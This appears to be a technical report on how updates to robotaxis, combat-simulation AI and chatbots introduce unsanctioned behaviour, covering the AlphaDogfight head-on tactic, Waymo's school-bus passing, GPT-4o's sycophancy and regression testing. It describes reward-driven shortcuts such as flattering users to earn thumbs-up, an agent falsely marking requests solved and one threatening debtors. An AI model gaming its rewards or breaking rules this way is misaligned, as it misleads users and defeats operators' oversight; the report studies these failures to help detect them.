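# Detecting unsanctioned tactics that appear after updates to fielded autonomous systems

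## What is an unsanctioned tactic, and how can an update create one?

Developers continue to update robotaxis, military drones and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) after release by rewriting code, retraining neural networks, editing prompts and adjusting settings. Most updates fix faults or add abilities, but some also introduce behavior that nobody requested or approved. Updates have changed how Waymo's robotaxis and OpenAI's GPT-4o model behave, and US policy on autonomous weapons calls for new tests after a software change. Operators need to find new behavior before it can do much harm, ideally before the update is released.

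A fielded autonomous system is a system in real use that chooses actions without a person approving each one. Its operator is the organization or unit that runs it, such as a taxi company or a squadron. Its developer, which may be a different organization, builds and updates it. An update is any change to code, model weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network), prompts, settings or data that alters what the system runs.

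A tactic is a recurring pattern of action that the system uses to pursue its task. For example, a robotaxi has a tactic if it rolls through stop signs whenever the crossing looks empty, whereas misreading one stop sign is an error. A tactic is unsanctioned if the operator's rules, the law or the approved design does not permit it, even if it works.

### Three outcomes of an update

Suppose a robotaxi company installs a new driving model. Afterwards the cars may ignore a police officer's hand signals, which they used to obey. This is a regression, because the new version gets wrong something the old version did correctly. The cars may also begin to leave more room around cyclists, a new behavior that every rule permits. Or they may start letting passengers out in bus lanes, because stopping there saves a minute of looking for a legal space. This last change is an unsanctioned tactic, and it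 is the hardest of the three to notice, since trips get shorter and passengers may well rate them higher.

Whether engineers would call the bus-lane habit a regression depends partly on whether the company already had a bus-lane test with a known right answer. If it did, the new version would fail the test, and the failure would be logged with the others. Without that test, the company would see changes only in the metrics it was hoping to improve.

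### A working definition

Call the version in service A, the updated version B, and the set of permitted behaviors S. For a pattern of action t, let p_A(t) be the share of runs in which version A shows the pattern, and p_B(t) the share for version B over the same range of situations. The target of detection is a pattern for which

p_A(t) ≤ ε,  p_B(t) − p_A(t) ≥ δ,  and t ∉ S.

In words, the pattern is absent or very rare under A, materially more common under B, and outside the permitted set. The operator chooses the thresholds ε and δ based on how often the system acts and how much harm the pattern does. Rates that look negligible as percentages can produce very different counts. In a fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day, a maneuver that occurs once in a million trips turns up about every fifty days. If the rate rises to once in ten thousand trips, it turns up twice a day.

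The condition on A excludes faults that predate the update. These may be serious, but comparing versions cannot reveal them because both versions have them. The phrase "the same range of situations" is needed because a fleet that moves to a rainier city will drive differently even without an update.

A harder problem is that the operator has no ready-made list of patterns to count. Someone has to decide how finely to describe behavior, and a coarse description can hide the change. For example, two versions of a program that flies a fighter aircraft may "turn toward the opponent and fire" equally often, even though one fires from behind the opponent and the other fires head-on.

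### The AlphaDogfight Trials

That difference decided a contest in 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted to know whether AI could learn the basic maneuvers of a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built a simulator and eight teams entered programs to fly simulated F-16s. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Its program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, five fights to none. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the program manager's caution that this happened in a "limited environment."

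The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Heron's program would turn at once toward its enemy, fly straight at it while firing, and veer off at the last moment, sometimes coming within 100 feet of a collision. It made 213 kills against the other programs and lost 16 times.

The scoring explains a good deal of this. Lockheed Martin's team set out the formula in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent lay inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet, and the damage per second was

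D = (3000 − d) / 2500.

The rate is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0.1 at 2,750 feet. It depends only on distance, so a shot from the front scored as much as a shot from behind. Human pilots try to get behind an opponent, where the opponent cannot shoot back, but that takes time and the opponent resists. Flying head on brings the two aircraft together quickly, and whichever aims better in the next few seconds wins. The simulator also made this easier, because it gave each program the opponent's exact position and speed, without sensor noise.

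The final supports this. Pope and colleagues report that their program scored 7 percent more shots than Heron's but took them from farther away, so each did less damage. It usually gained the advantage if it survived the first head-on exchange, but mostly it did not survive. This is a rival's analysis, and how Heron trained its program is a separate question, but any program trained to win under that formula would have had the same incentive.

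Human pilots are not allowed to fight this way in training. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), dated six weeks before the final, an attacker must stop any gun attack within 9,000 feet if the aspect angle is more than 135 degrees. Pilots measure aspect from the target's tail, so 180 degrees means nose to nose. The aircraft must also stay at least 500 feet apart. The contest scored shots only within 3,000 feet, so the rules require a pilot to break off every shot it rewarded from near the opponent's nose. The successor manual, the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), keeps both limits.

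Banger habitually observed those limits, and he said afterwards that the program was not bound by them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, he began the match by following the basic rules and departed from them only as he learned how his opponent flew. The 5–0 score therefore reflects both skill and the different limits on each side.

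It is debatable whether the tactic was unsanctioned, since the contest allowed it and the Air Force wrote its limits for training flights, not for war. Still, one reason for keeping a distance also applies in combat. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. Pope and colleagues likewise had in mind missions on which self-preservation is paramount and nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible. A commander with cheap uncrewed aircraft to spare might decide otherwise. The same maneuver can therefore be in S for one unit and outside it for another, and a tester who does not know which unit will fly the aircraft cannot tell from watching the maneuver whether it is sanctioned.

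The trials illustrate only one condition of the definition, t ∉ S. Heron's program was a contest entry with no approved predecessor in service, so there is no version A.

### Why S is only partly written down

The Air Force instruction runs to 85 pages but does not fully define S. It leaves situations it does not clearly define to "sound pilot judgement," makes exceptions (a fighter attacking a helicopter may break the head-on gun rule if everyone keeps to assigned altitudes), and allows commanders to grant waivers. Separate manuals for each aircraft and local supplements add further limits. Even combining all these documents would not give the complete S for one flight, because some of what pilots know has not been written down.

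People write rules mainly against things that people do. A training manual for humans doesn't need to ban a maneuver that no human would try, but a system that learns by trial and error might try it. So when a comparison of A and B finds a difference, the written rules sometimes permit it and sometimes forbid it, but quite often they don't cover it. Someone with authority then has to decide whether to allow it, and that decision becomes a new line in S.

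DARPA's 2020 simulator program had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). For later flights in a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, the team encoded safety rules for the AI pilot. The commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School told The Debrief that the learning programs then broke no training rules during the test campaign. This is good evidence that the programs followed the written rules, but it leaves open whether they did anything a pilot would have objected to that the rules don't mention.

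### Four routes from an update to a tactic

**Changing one component can cause a system to use an old feature in new situations.** Suppose a warehouse robot can push light obstacles aside, but has only ever pushed empty boxes. A new vision model classifies more objects as light, and the robot starts pushing people's bags out of its way.

The code for pushing has not changed, so a review of what changed would miss it. The same thing could happen in Lockheed Martin's dogfighter, which had three separately trained flying policies and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. Two of the policies would attack head on. Retraining only the selector could bring those attacks into fights where the earlier selector would have avoided them, though Pope and colleagues report no such accident.

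Changes that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. For example, one change might let a delivery drone fly lower in strong wind, and another might let it take a shorter route when its battery is low. With both changes, a drone that is low on charge in strong wind could cross a schoolyard at head height.

Each change passes its own tests, but an update with 20 changes contains 190 pairs of changes, plus combinations of three or more. Few developers will test every pair in every kind of weather.

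**A changed training objective can reward a shortcut.** For example, if a developer starts rewarding a customer-service agent for closing requests within an hour, the new version could learn to mark difficult requests as solved and invite the customer to open a new request.

The dogfight contest is a real example. Lockheed Martin's team trained one policy with a reward for pointing at the opponent from directly behind. For the two "shooter" policies, the team replaced that reward with one that depended only on where the nose pointed, and these policies learned to attack from all sides, including head on. Pope and colleagues attribute the result to that replacement. It may not be the only cause, since the shooters also lacked a penalty for getting too close and trained from different starting positions, but the direction of the effect is what one would expect.

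The same team also saw a subtler unintended shortcut. To give the program more practice at firing, the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten during training. In the contest, the program tended to break off inside 800 feet and maneuver for a better position, giving away fights it had nearly won. The team suspects the inflated health was the cause. More generally, DeMay and colleagues write that extra rewards an expert designs to speed up learning often encourage behavior the expert did not intend.

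**Editing a setting or prompt can change what the system treats as its task.** For example, an operator changes an office agent's instructions from "answer questions about late invoices" to "get late invoices paid," and the agent starts threatening customers with lawsuits.

This update is an edit of a few words that leaves the weights unchanged. The operator may make it without the developer ever finding out.

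### What the operator knows and what the developer knows

More often, the operator knows less about the update than the developer does. The developer has the list of code changes, the training data, the reward function and the rejected versions, while the operator may get only a finished program and a page of release notes. In the dogfight trials, the teams likewise submitted finished programs, which APL ran.

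Lockheed Martin's team built 13 versions of its layered program and entered the one with the best total of wins minus losses against three test opponents. Between the sixth and seventh versions, the team removed the selector's penalty for being anywhere but behind the opponent, added a penalty for pointing away from the opponent, and added a third flying policy. The total rose from 95 to 111. The results table separates wins by gunfire from wins in which the opponent flew too low, but it has no column for the direction of attack. An operator who received only that table would see the improved total but could not tell whether the program now attacked head on more often.

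Rapid updates make this worse. The X-62A team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, or close to 5,000 lines per flight. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team sometimes revised flight control software within a day, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says an updated agent can fly again within hours. Those engineers and testers worked as one team, but a separate operator receiving updates at that rate would struggle to read the notes, let alone test the changes they describe.

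The developer's knowledge is also incomplete. It knows what it changed but not necessarily what the change does, and it may know little about where and on what equipment the system will run. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics chips. The program acted 50 times per simulated second, so the differences accumulated and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team remedied this by training with the numbers cut to fewer decimal places. It could do so because it had run the program on both kinds of chip and noticed the discrepancy.

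## What behavior changes have followed real updates?

After a software update in 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, began to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo took weeks to trace the behavior to its cause, even though it both develops the driving software and operates the cars. The public knows an unusual amount about this case because American law requires companies to report every safety recall, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, publishes the reports.

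### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of what went wrong. The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of "priority vehicles," which include public buses and school buses. In the August 20, 2025 release, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out. According to Waymo, this never happened before the August release.

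The behavior closely fits the definition of an unsanctioned tactic because it recurred, served a purpose, was illegal, and, according to Waymo, was absent from the previous version. It also followed the first of the four routes from an update to a tactic, in which a changed component brings an old feature into new situations.

Waymo's report to NHTSA does not list the tests that the August release had passed. The cars slowed or stopped for the buses, so they would probably have passed a test of whether they could recognize a school bus, as well as a driving test that ended when the car stopped. A test could have revealed the problem only if it continued while the bus was stopped, and perhaps only if other traffic was moving around the bus.

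Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On September 22, its field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation. Waymo later determined that this was the first known instance of the new behavior.

*Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that WXIA-TV, an Atlanta television station, aired a video of another instance that month of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) also gives the date as September 22. It says the car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, drove around its front near children who were getting off, and continued down its left side past the stop arm. Waymo described a car slowing to 5 mph, which doesn't quite match this account, so there may have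 been two events that day or two descriptions of one.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often. They identified the behavior and wrote a software change to stop it. On October 17, NHTSA opened its own investigation. The agency had only one incident on file, from a news report, but considered earlier ones likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

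The rest of the sequence ran as follows:

- **October 30:** Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the change as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule.
- **November 5 to 17:** After validating the hotfix, Waymo installed it across the fleet in increments.
- **December 2:** Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall.
- **December 10:** Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

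Waymo therefore repaired the last car about nine weeks after broad deployment, and the recall decision came at about eleven weeks. The recall changed nothing on the road, since every car already had the new software, but it put the explanation on the public record. It came after Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on November 24 whether it had a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

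### Twelve citations and a longer list

Waymo told NHTSA of 12 traffic citations related to the behavior, all between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 14 or 15 million miles in that time, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. If Waymo had first given the release to 5 percent of the fleet, those cars would have taken about twelve weeks to receive one citation at that rate.

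Miles driven are a poor measure here because most miles include no school bus. The number of times a car met a stopped school bus is a better measure, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle. Citations are also a poor measure of how often the cars passed illegally, since an illegal pass leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

In Austin, Texas, cameras record most of the illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that the Atlanta incident led the district to review its footage, which showed passes by Waymo cars from the first week of classes in August onward. The district had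 listed 19 passes when its lawyers wrote to Waymo on November 20. The count rose to 20 by early December and 24 by mid-January.

The evidence suggests that the Austin list is not simply a fuller count of the same fault. Even if all 12 of Waymo's citations came from Austin, they would not account for seven of the first 19 passes. The August passes also came before the new release was broadly deployed and before the first event that Waymo attributes to it. A few cars may have received the release early, which could account for some of these passes, though Waymo has not said so.

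The descriptions of the cars' behavior also differ. The recall covers cars that stopped or began to stop and then set off again. The district's head of transportation, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that many of the cars treated the bus like a stop sign, which sounds like the recalled behavior, but that some did not stop at all before approaching. FOX 7 Austin describes footage of cars accelerating past buses while students got on and off. Those cars may have failed to recognize the bus or its signals. If the older software did the same, the August update did not cause the fault.

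At least one entry on the list had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car traveling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus. It then sent a question to a human remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

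A software fix for the August fault would not have prevented the January pass, because the car did wait until a person gave it false information. But that person is part of the system Waymo operates, so an update that makes cars request help more often or changes the wording of the question can change the rate of wrong answers, even if the driving software handles each answer as before. NHTSA also requested the criteria that the software or a remote assistant uses to decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped bus.

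Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. That may be true, but the comparison depends on illegal passes per encounter with a school bus, and Waymo's statement gave no such figures. According to School Transportation News, Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district began working with the camera company. However, people also drive far more cars past those buses than Waymo does. A lower rate than people's would matter in judging how dangerous the tactic is, but the tactic would still be illegal.

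### What the November fix did

After the hotfix, the software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo told NHTSA that the same release included other improvements to behavior around school buses. Combining the changes was sensible for safety, but it makes the effect of each one harder to determine.

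Austin's officials concluded that the fix had failed. Their letter of November 20 counted five passes after November 5, when Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place. But the rollout began on November 5 and lasted until November 17, so a car still running the old software could have made any of the passes before the 17th. Those passes are weak evidence about the new software, though they do show that Waymo's assurance was premature.

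The later passes are better evidence because every car had the update by then. The district's count rose by five between the letter and mid-January. One of the five was the remote assistant's mistake on January 12. The NTSB also lists a January 14 incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, but has not yet given a cause.

Between those two dates and the letter, in early December, Waymo and the district tested together for four hours. The district lent a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. Four hours is very little time to look for something that may happen once in hundreds of encounters. A parking lot also may not reproduce the problem if the software has to predict the movements of surrounding traffic before it concludes that the car is in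 the way. The test could usefully show that the cars recognized seven types of bus, but the August release may have been able to do that too.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours. Waymo declined and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, considered the software fixes sufficient.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began a recall query to determine whether Waymo's remedy for school bus violations had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents. It closed its earlier investigation in favor of the new one, according to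 Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has significantly improved the cars' behavior and has received no school bus citations since March.

These two statements are compatible, and neither establishes whether the fix worked. The August release was in broad use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while the period after the fix was longer. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate, most incidents would fall in the longer period. This could happen even if the fix had cut the rate, provided the later period was long enough. People also look harder for a problem once it has been in the news. Waymo's lack of citations since March covers a summer, when few school buses run, and leaves out any pass that nobody recorded.

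The number of illegal passes per encounter for each software version, with the passes sorted by cause, would settle the matter. NHTSA asked for most of the data needed to work this out in December 2025. It requested the exact software version in each incident, every relevant design change since March 2020 with the versions before and after, how Waymo first learned of each incident, and an explanation of each decision the software made. Little of this is public. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's summary keeps the manufacturer's count and the total count confidential. The NTSB's investigation of the Austin incidents is still open.

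### A second remedy and its aftermath

Waymo's freeway recalls of 2026 raise a similar question about repairs, although no update is known to have caused the original fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved the cars' information about closures, and then lifted the restriction. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

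The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, which suggests a longstanding weakness rather than a new tactic. Waymo sent out a remedy in June, resumed freeway trips on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. The cars later began entering closed lanes again. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo says none caused a collision or injury.

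California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company filed a new recall on November 19 and was still working on a remedy. The June software may have left part of the original fault in place, or a later update may have weakened the repair. An operator needs to know which happened, because an incomplete repair requires a better fix, while a repair weakened by an update requires better checks on every later release.

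Taking the cars off the freeway is a crude remedy, but unlike the November 2025 hotfix, it doesn't require a correct understanding of the cause to work.

### Tesla's one-day release

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta steered, accelerated and braked in ordinary traffic under a human driver's supervision, so it falls just outside the definition of a fielded autonomous system. Version 10.3, which Tesla began sending to cars in October 2021, is still a useful comparison because its problems appeared quickly. Some cars gave false collision warnings, and some braked hard when no collision was imminent.

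In its report on recall 21V-846, Tesla traced the fault to a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer. The neural networks on one chip then ran less regularly than they should have, so the car misjudged the speed of other vehicles and braked unnecessarily. This was a malfunction and hardly a tactic, since unnecessary braking doesn't help a car reach its destination. It was also a regression, because the previous software version had not done it.

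Tesla's internal tests of the release had found a different regression, in some left turns at traffic lights, but missed the false alarms. Drivers noticed them within hours and complained. Tesla withdrew the version within about a day, returned cars to version 10.2 and soon sent out a corrected 10.3.1. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said at the time that internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in every condition, and that this was why Tesla had a public beta. That is a fair description of the limits of testing, but it also means that drivers did part of the testing on public roads.

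Every affected car had a driver who felt the brakes and could report it the same evening. Waymo's cars often have no one inside watching the road, and the one that passed the Austin bus on January 12 was empty.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the mistake, is more informative about testing than anything Waymo has published on the school buses.

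The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. OpenAI had tested many such adjustments separately before combining them. One change added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. The signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press under a reply.

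People tend to press thumbs-up when the model agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI presented this as a probable explanation, not as the result of an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, which was too much attention to short-term feedback.

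The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's written principles for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, so the behavior was almost certainly unsanctioned. It is less clear that the behavior was new. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it described the updated model as "noticeably more sycophantic," which implies that the earlier one was somewhat sycophantic too. The case meets the working definition only if one describes the pattern so narrowly that the old version rarely showed it, for example as encouraging a user to act on an angry impulse.

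The update had passed through four kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations**, which are stored sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- **An A/B test**, in which a small number of users received the new version, suggested that they liked it.
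- **Expert testers** talked with the model at length, and some of them reported that it felt slightly off.

None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. One of the A/B test's measures was also flawed: it was the share of thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. The model would be expected to score well on it whether it had become more helpful or merely more flattering. OpenAI could learn from the test what users liked in the short run, but not that this was the wrong thing to aim for.

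The remaining check was the testers, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few people felt uneasy about it. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call."

OpenAI does not report how often testers feel the same unease about updates that turn out well, so this case does not show that companies should always listen to uneasy testers. If some expert finds every new model slightly off, the warning carries little information. The case better supports following up such a warning with a specific test. OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations had bothered them, written a few hundred similar ones and compared the two versions' replies, which might have taken a day or two.

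OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. It monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took around 24 hours.

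OpenAI responded quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a great many conversations took place in those few days. Most users also had no reason to be suspicious. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. It later admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes.

OpenAI's rollback had an advantage over Waymo's hotfix because it restored a version whose behavior OpenAI already knew from use. A hotfix is another new version, which could also behave unexpectedly. But a rollback also removes any improvements in the update, and an operator may not want to restore an older version with a safety fault that the update repaired.

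### Changes outside the model

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI changed the model itself. Two other incidents in 2025 came from the software around a model, so comparing the old and new weights would not have detected either one.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI said the cause was a code change upstream of the bot, independent of the underlying language model. The change had restored a few lines of old instructions to Grok's prompt, including instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok matched their tone. The change was live for 16 hours. Because Grok answers in public, users saw and spread the posts almost at once, and xAI removed the instructions.

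In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's postmortem that September, the company eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that serve the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of input, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a third interfered with how the models chose the next word. The bugs overlapped and affected different users on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

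The Claude bugs produced errors, not a tactic, but they are relevant because the first lasted for weeks at a company that tests its models heavily. The tests ran on a basically sound model, while some users received something slightly different.

In robotaxis, the line between the model and the surrounding software is harder to draw. Waymo changed a prediction method, and a separate yielding feature turned the predictions into a wrong action. In Tesla's case, a problem in the communication between chips affected the neural networks and, through them, the car's driving. An operator's tests should therefore run the complete system as customers will use it, including the prompts, the servers and any remote assistants.

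### How long detection took

Times in the table run from the start of the release, or from broad deployment for Waymo. "First detector" means whoever first saw the behavior, even if they did not yet understand it.

| Update | First detector | First sign | Operator recognizes the problem | Behavior removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, August 2025 release | Waymo's field monitoring; a video from Atlanta may show another event that day | About 1 week | 2 to 6 weeks | Hotfix complete after about 9 weeks; effect disputed |
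| Tesla FSD Beta 10.3, October 2021 | Drivers | Hours | Within a day | Version withdrawn after about a day |
| OpenAI GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some expert testers | Before release | 3 days | Rollback complete after about 5 days |
| xAI Grok, July 2025 | Users on X | Hours | Within a day | 16 hours |
| Anthropic Claude, August 2025 | Users | Days to weeks | Several weeks | More than a month for the longest-lasting bug |

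How often the behavior occurred and how clearly a single instance showed that something was wrong seem to explain most of the differences. GPT-4o could flatter someone in any of millions of conversations a day, whereas a Waymo car could pass a school bus only when it met one on a school day with the stop arm out. A single instance is enough to reveal a problem when a car brakes for no reason or a chatbot praises Hitler, but a somewhat worse answer from Claude looks like chance until many people compare their experiences.

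Developers can see the first sign of a problem long before they recognize the problem. Waymo had an example within about a week, and OpenAI had a warning before release, but both needed more time to see that the example belonged to a pattern and that the update had caused it. Faster monitoring would shorten only the time to the first sign. To recognize the pattern and its cause, somebody has to compare the new version's record with the old one's, which is roughly what Waymo's engineers were doing in October when they examined the rising rate.

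Outsiders played an important part in most of these cases, though in Waymo's this was partly luck. Someone in Atlanta happened to be filming, a television station aired the video, and the broadcast prompted both the federal investigation and Austin's search of its footage. Austin had footage to search because it had put cameras on every bus to catch human drivers. Waymo was also carrying passengers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco that autumn, and a pass in a district without such cameras could easily have gone unrecorded except in Waymo's own logs.

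These cases are a biased sample, because the table includes only behavior that somebody noticed, connected with an update and made public. It omits unsanctioned tactics that are still undiscovered, whose detection lags are already long and still growing, so the typical lag is probably longer than these examples suggest. Nobody can calculate from these cases how often an update creates an unsanctioned tactic, because companies do not publish how many updates they released without trouble.

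Disclosure is also uneven. Waymo and Tesla had to file recall reports, but no comparable rule required OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic to explain themselves in 2025. Those three companies did so after many users had already noticed the changes. Far fewer people would be able to notice an office agent that started cutting corners in one company's accounts department.

Public military cases are even rarer. An armed force that discovers a new, unwanted behavior in a drone has good reason to keep it secret, since an enemy could exploit it. The AlphaDogfight Trials are known in such detail because DARPA ran them in public.

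## What do regression tests catch, and what do they miss?

OpenAI's stored tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, but such tests are still the usual first check on an update, and US weapons policy also calls for them. Engineers run a collection of regression tests, called a regression suite, on every new version. The suite can show within hours that an update has broken something the old version did correctly, but it is much worse at revealing a tactic nobody expected.

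### Building and running a suite

For a robotaxi, each test is usually a short simulated scene. The developer stores the road layout, the weather and the movements of other road users, then adds a pass criterion, such as stopping before a crossing and waiting until the pedestrian has left it. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) explains that simulation is used because exhaustive testing on real roads would be costly, impractical and dangerous. For an office agent, the stored scenario might be a customer's request, a copy of the company's database and a list of the changes the agent may make to it.

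*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen test suite that covers a product's main workflows and its past failures. The suite runs automatically whenever somebody changes the language model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or much of the document collection. The Grok incident showed why prompts belong on that list. The new outputs don't have to match the old ones word for word, but they must not introduce problems such as new factual errors or weaker refusals.

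*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that learned systems often behave differently from run to run, so a test can pass once and then fail without any update. In a small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. The paper attributes this to a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but two runs are too few to distinguish that from chance.

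Developers therefore run each scenario many times and compare pass rates. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, counts a regression when

p_new < p_base − δ,

where p_base and p_new are the old and new versions' probabilities of passing and δ is the largest drop the operator will tolerate. The verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive, and an inconclusive verdict means that the test needs more runs. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of missing a real drop. Fifty scenarios would take 5,000 runs. If a complex run costs $5 to $15, checking one update costs $25,000 to $75,000. Stopping early once the evidence is clear reduced the number of runs by 78 percent in Bhardwaj's experiments, which covered three kinds of agent task.

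A release gate is the rule for deciding from these verdicts whether to release an update. An operator might block any update that fails a scenario involving possible injury, while accepting slightly lower pass rates elsewhere. The rule also has to cover inconclusive verdicts, because if they count as passes, a developer can get an update approved by running too few tests.

### The oracle problem

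Someone has to decide what counts as correct before a test can have a pass criterion. Software testers call the source of that judgment an oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining one is the oracle problem. A calculator is easy to test because arithmetic gives the correct answers, but a car can cross a junction safely along many paths. Bhardwaj, drawing on a survey by Barr and colleagues, notes that agents also often have a range of acceptable behaviors rather than a single correct one.

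Metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two runs, sometimes lets testers check a system without knowing the correct output. For example, an agent looking for the cheapest flight should choose the same flight when the list is reordered. But somebody still has to think of the relation, and an unsanctioned tactic may satisfy it. An agent that threatens every late payer with a lawsuit would pass a test that reorders the invoices, because it would make the same threats in any order.

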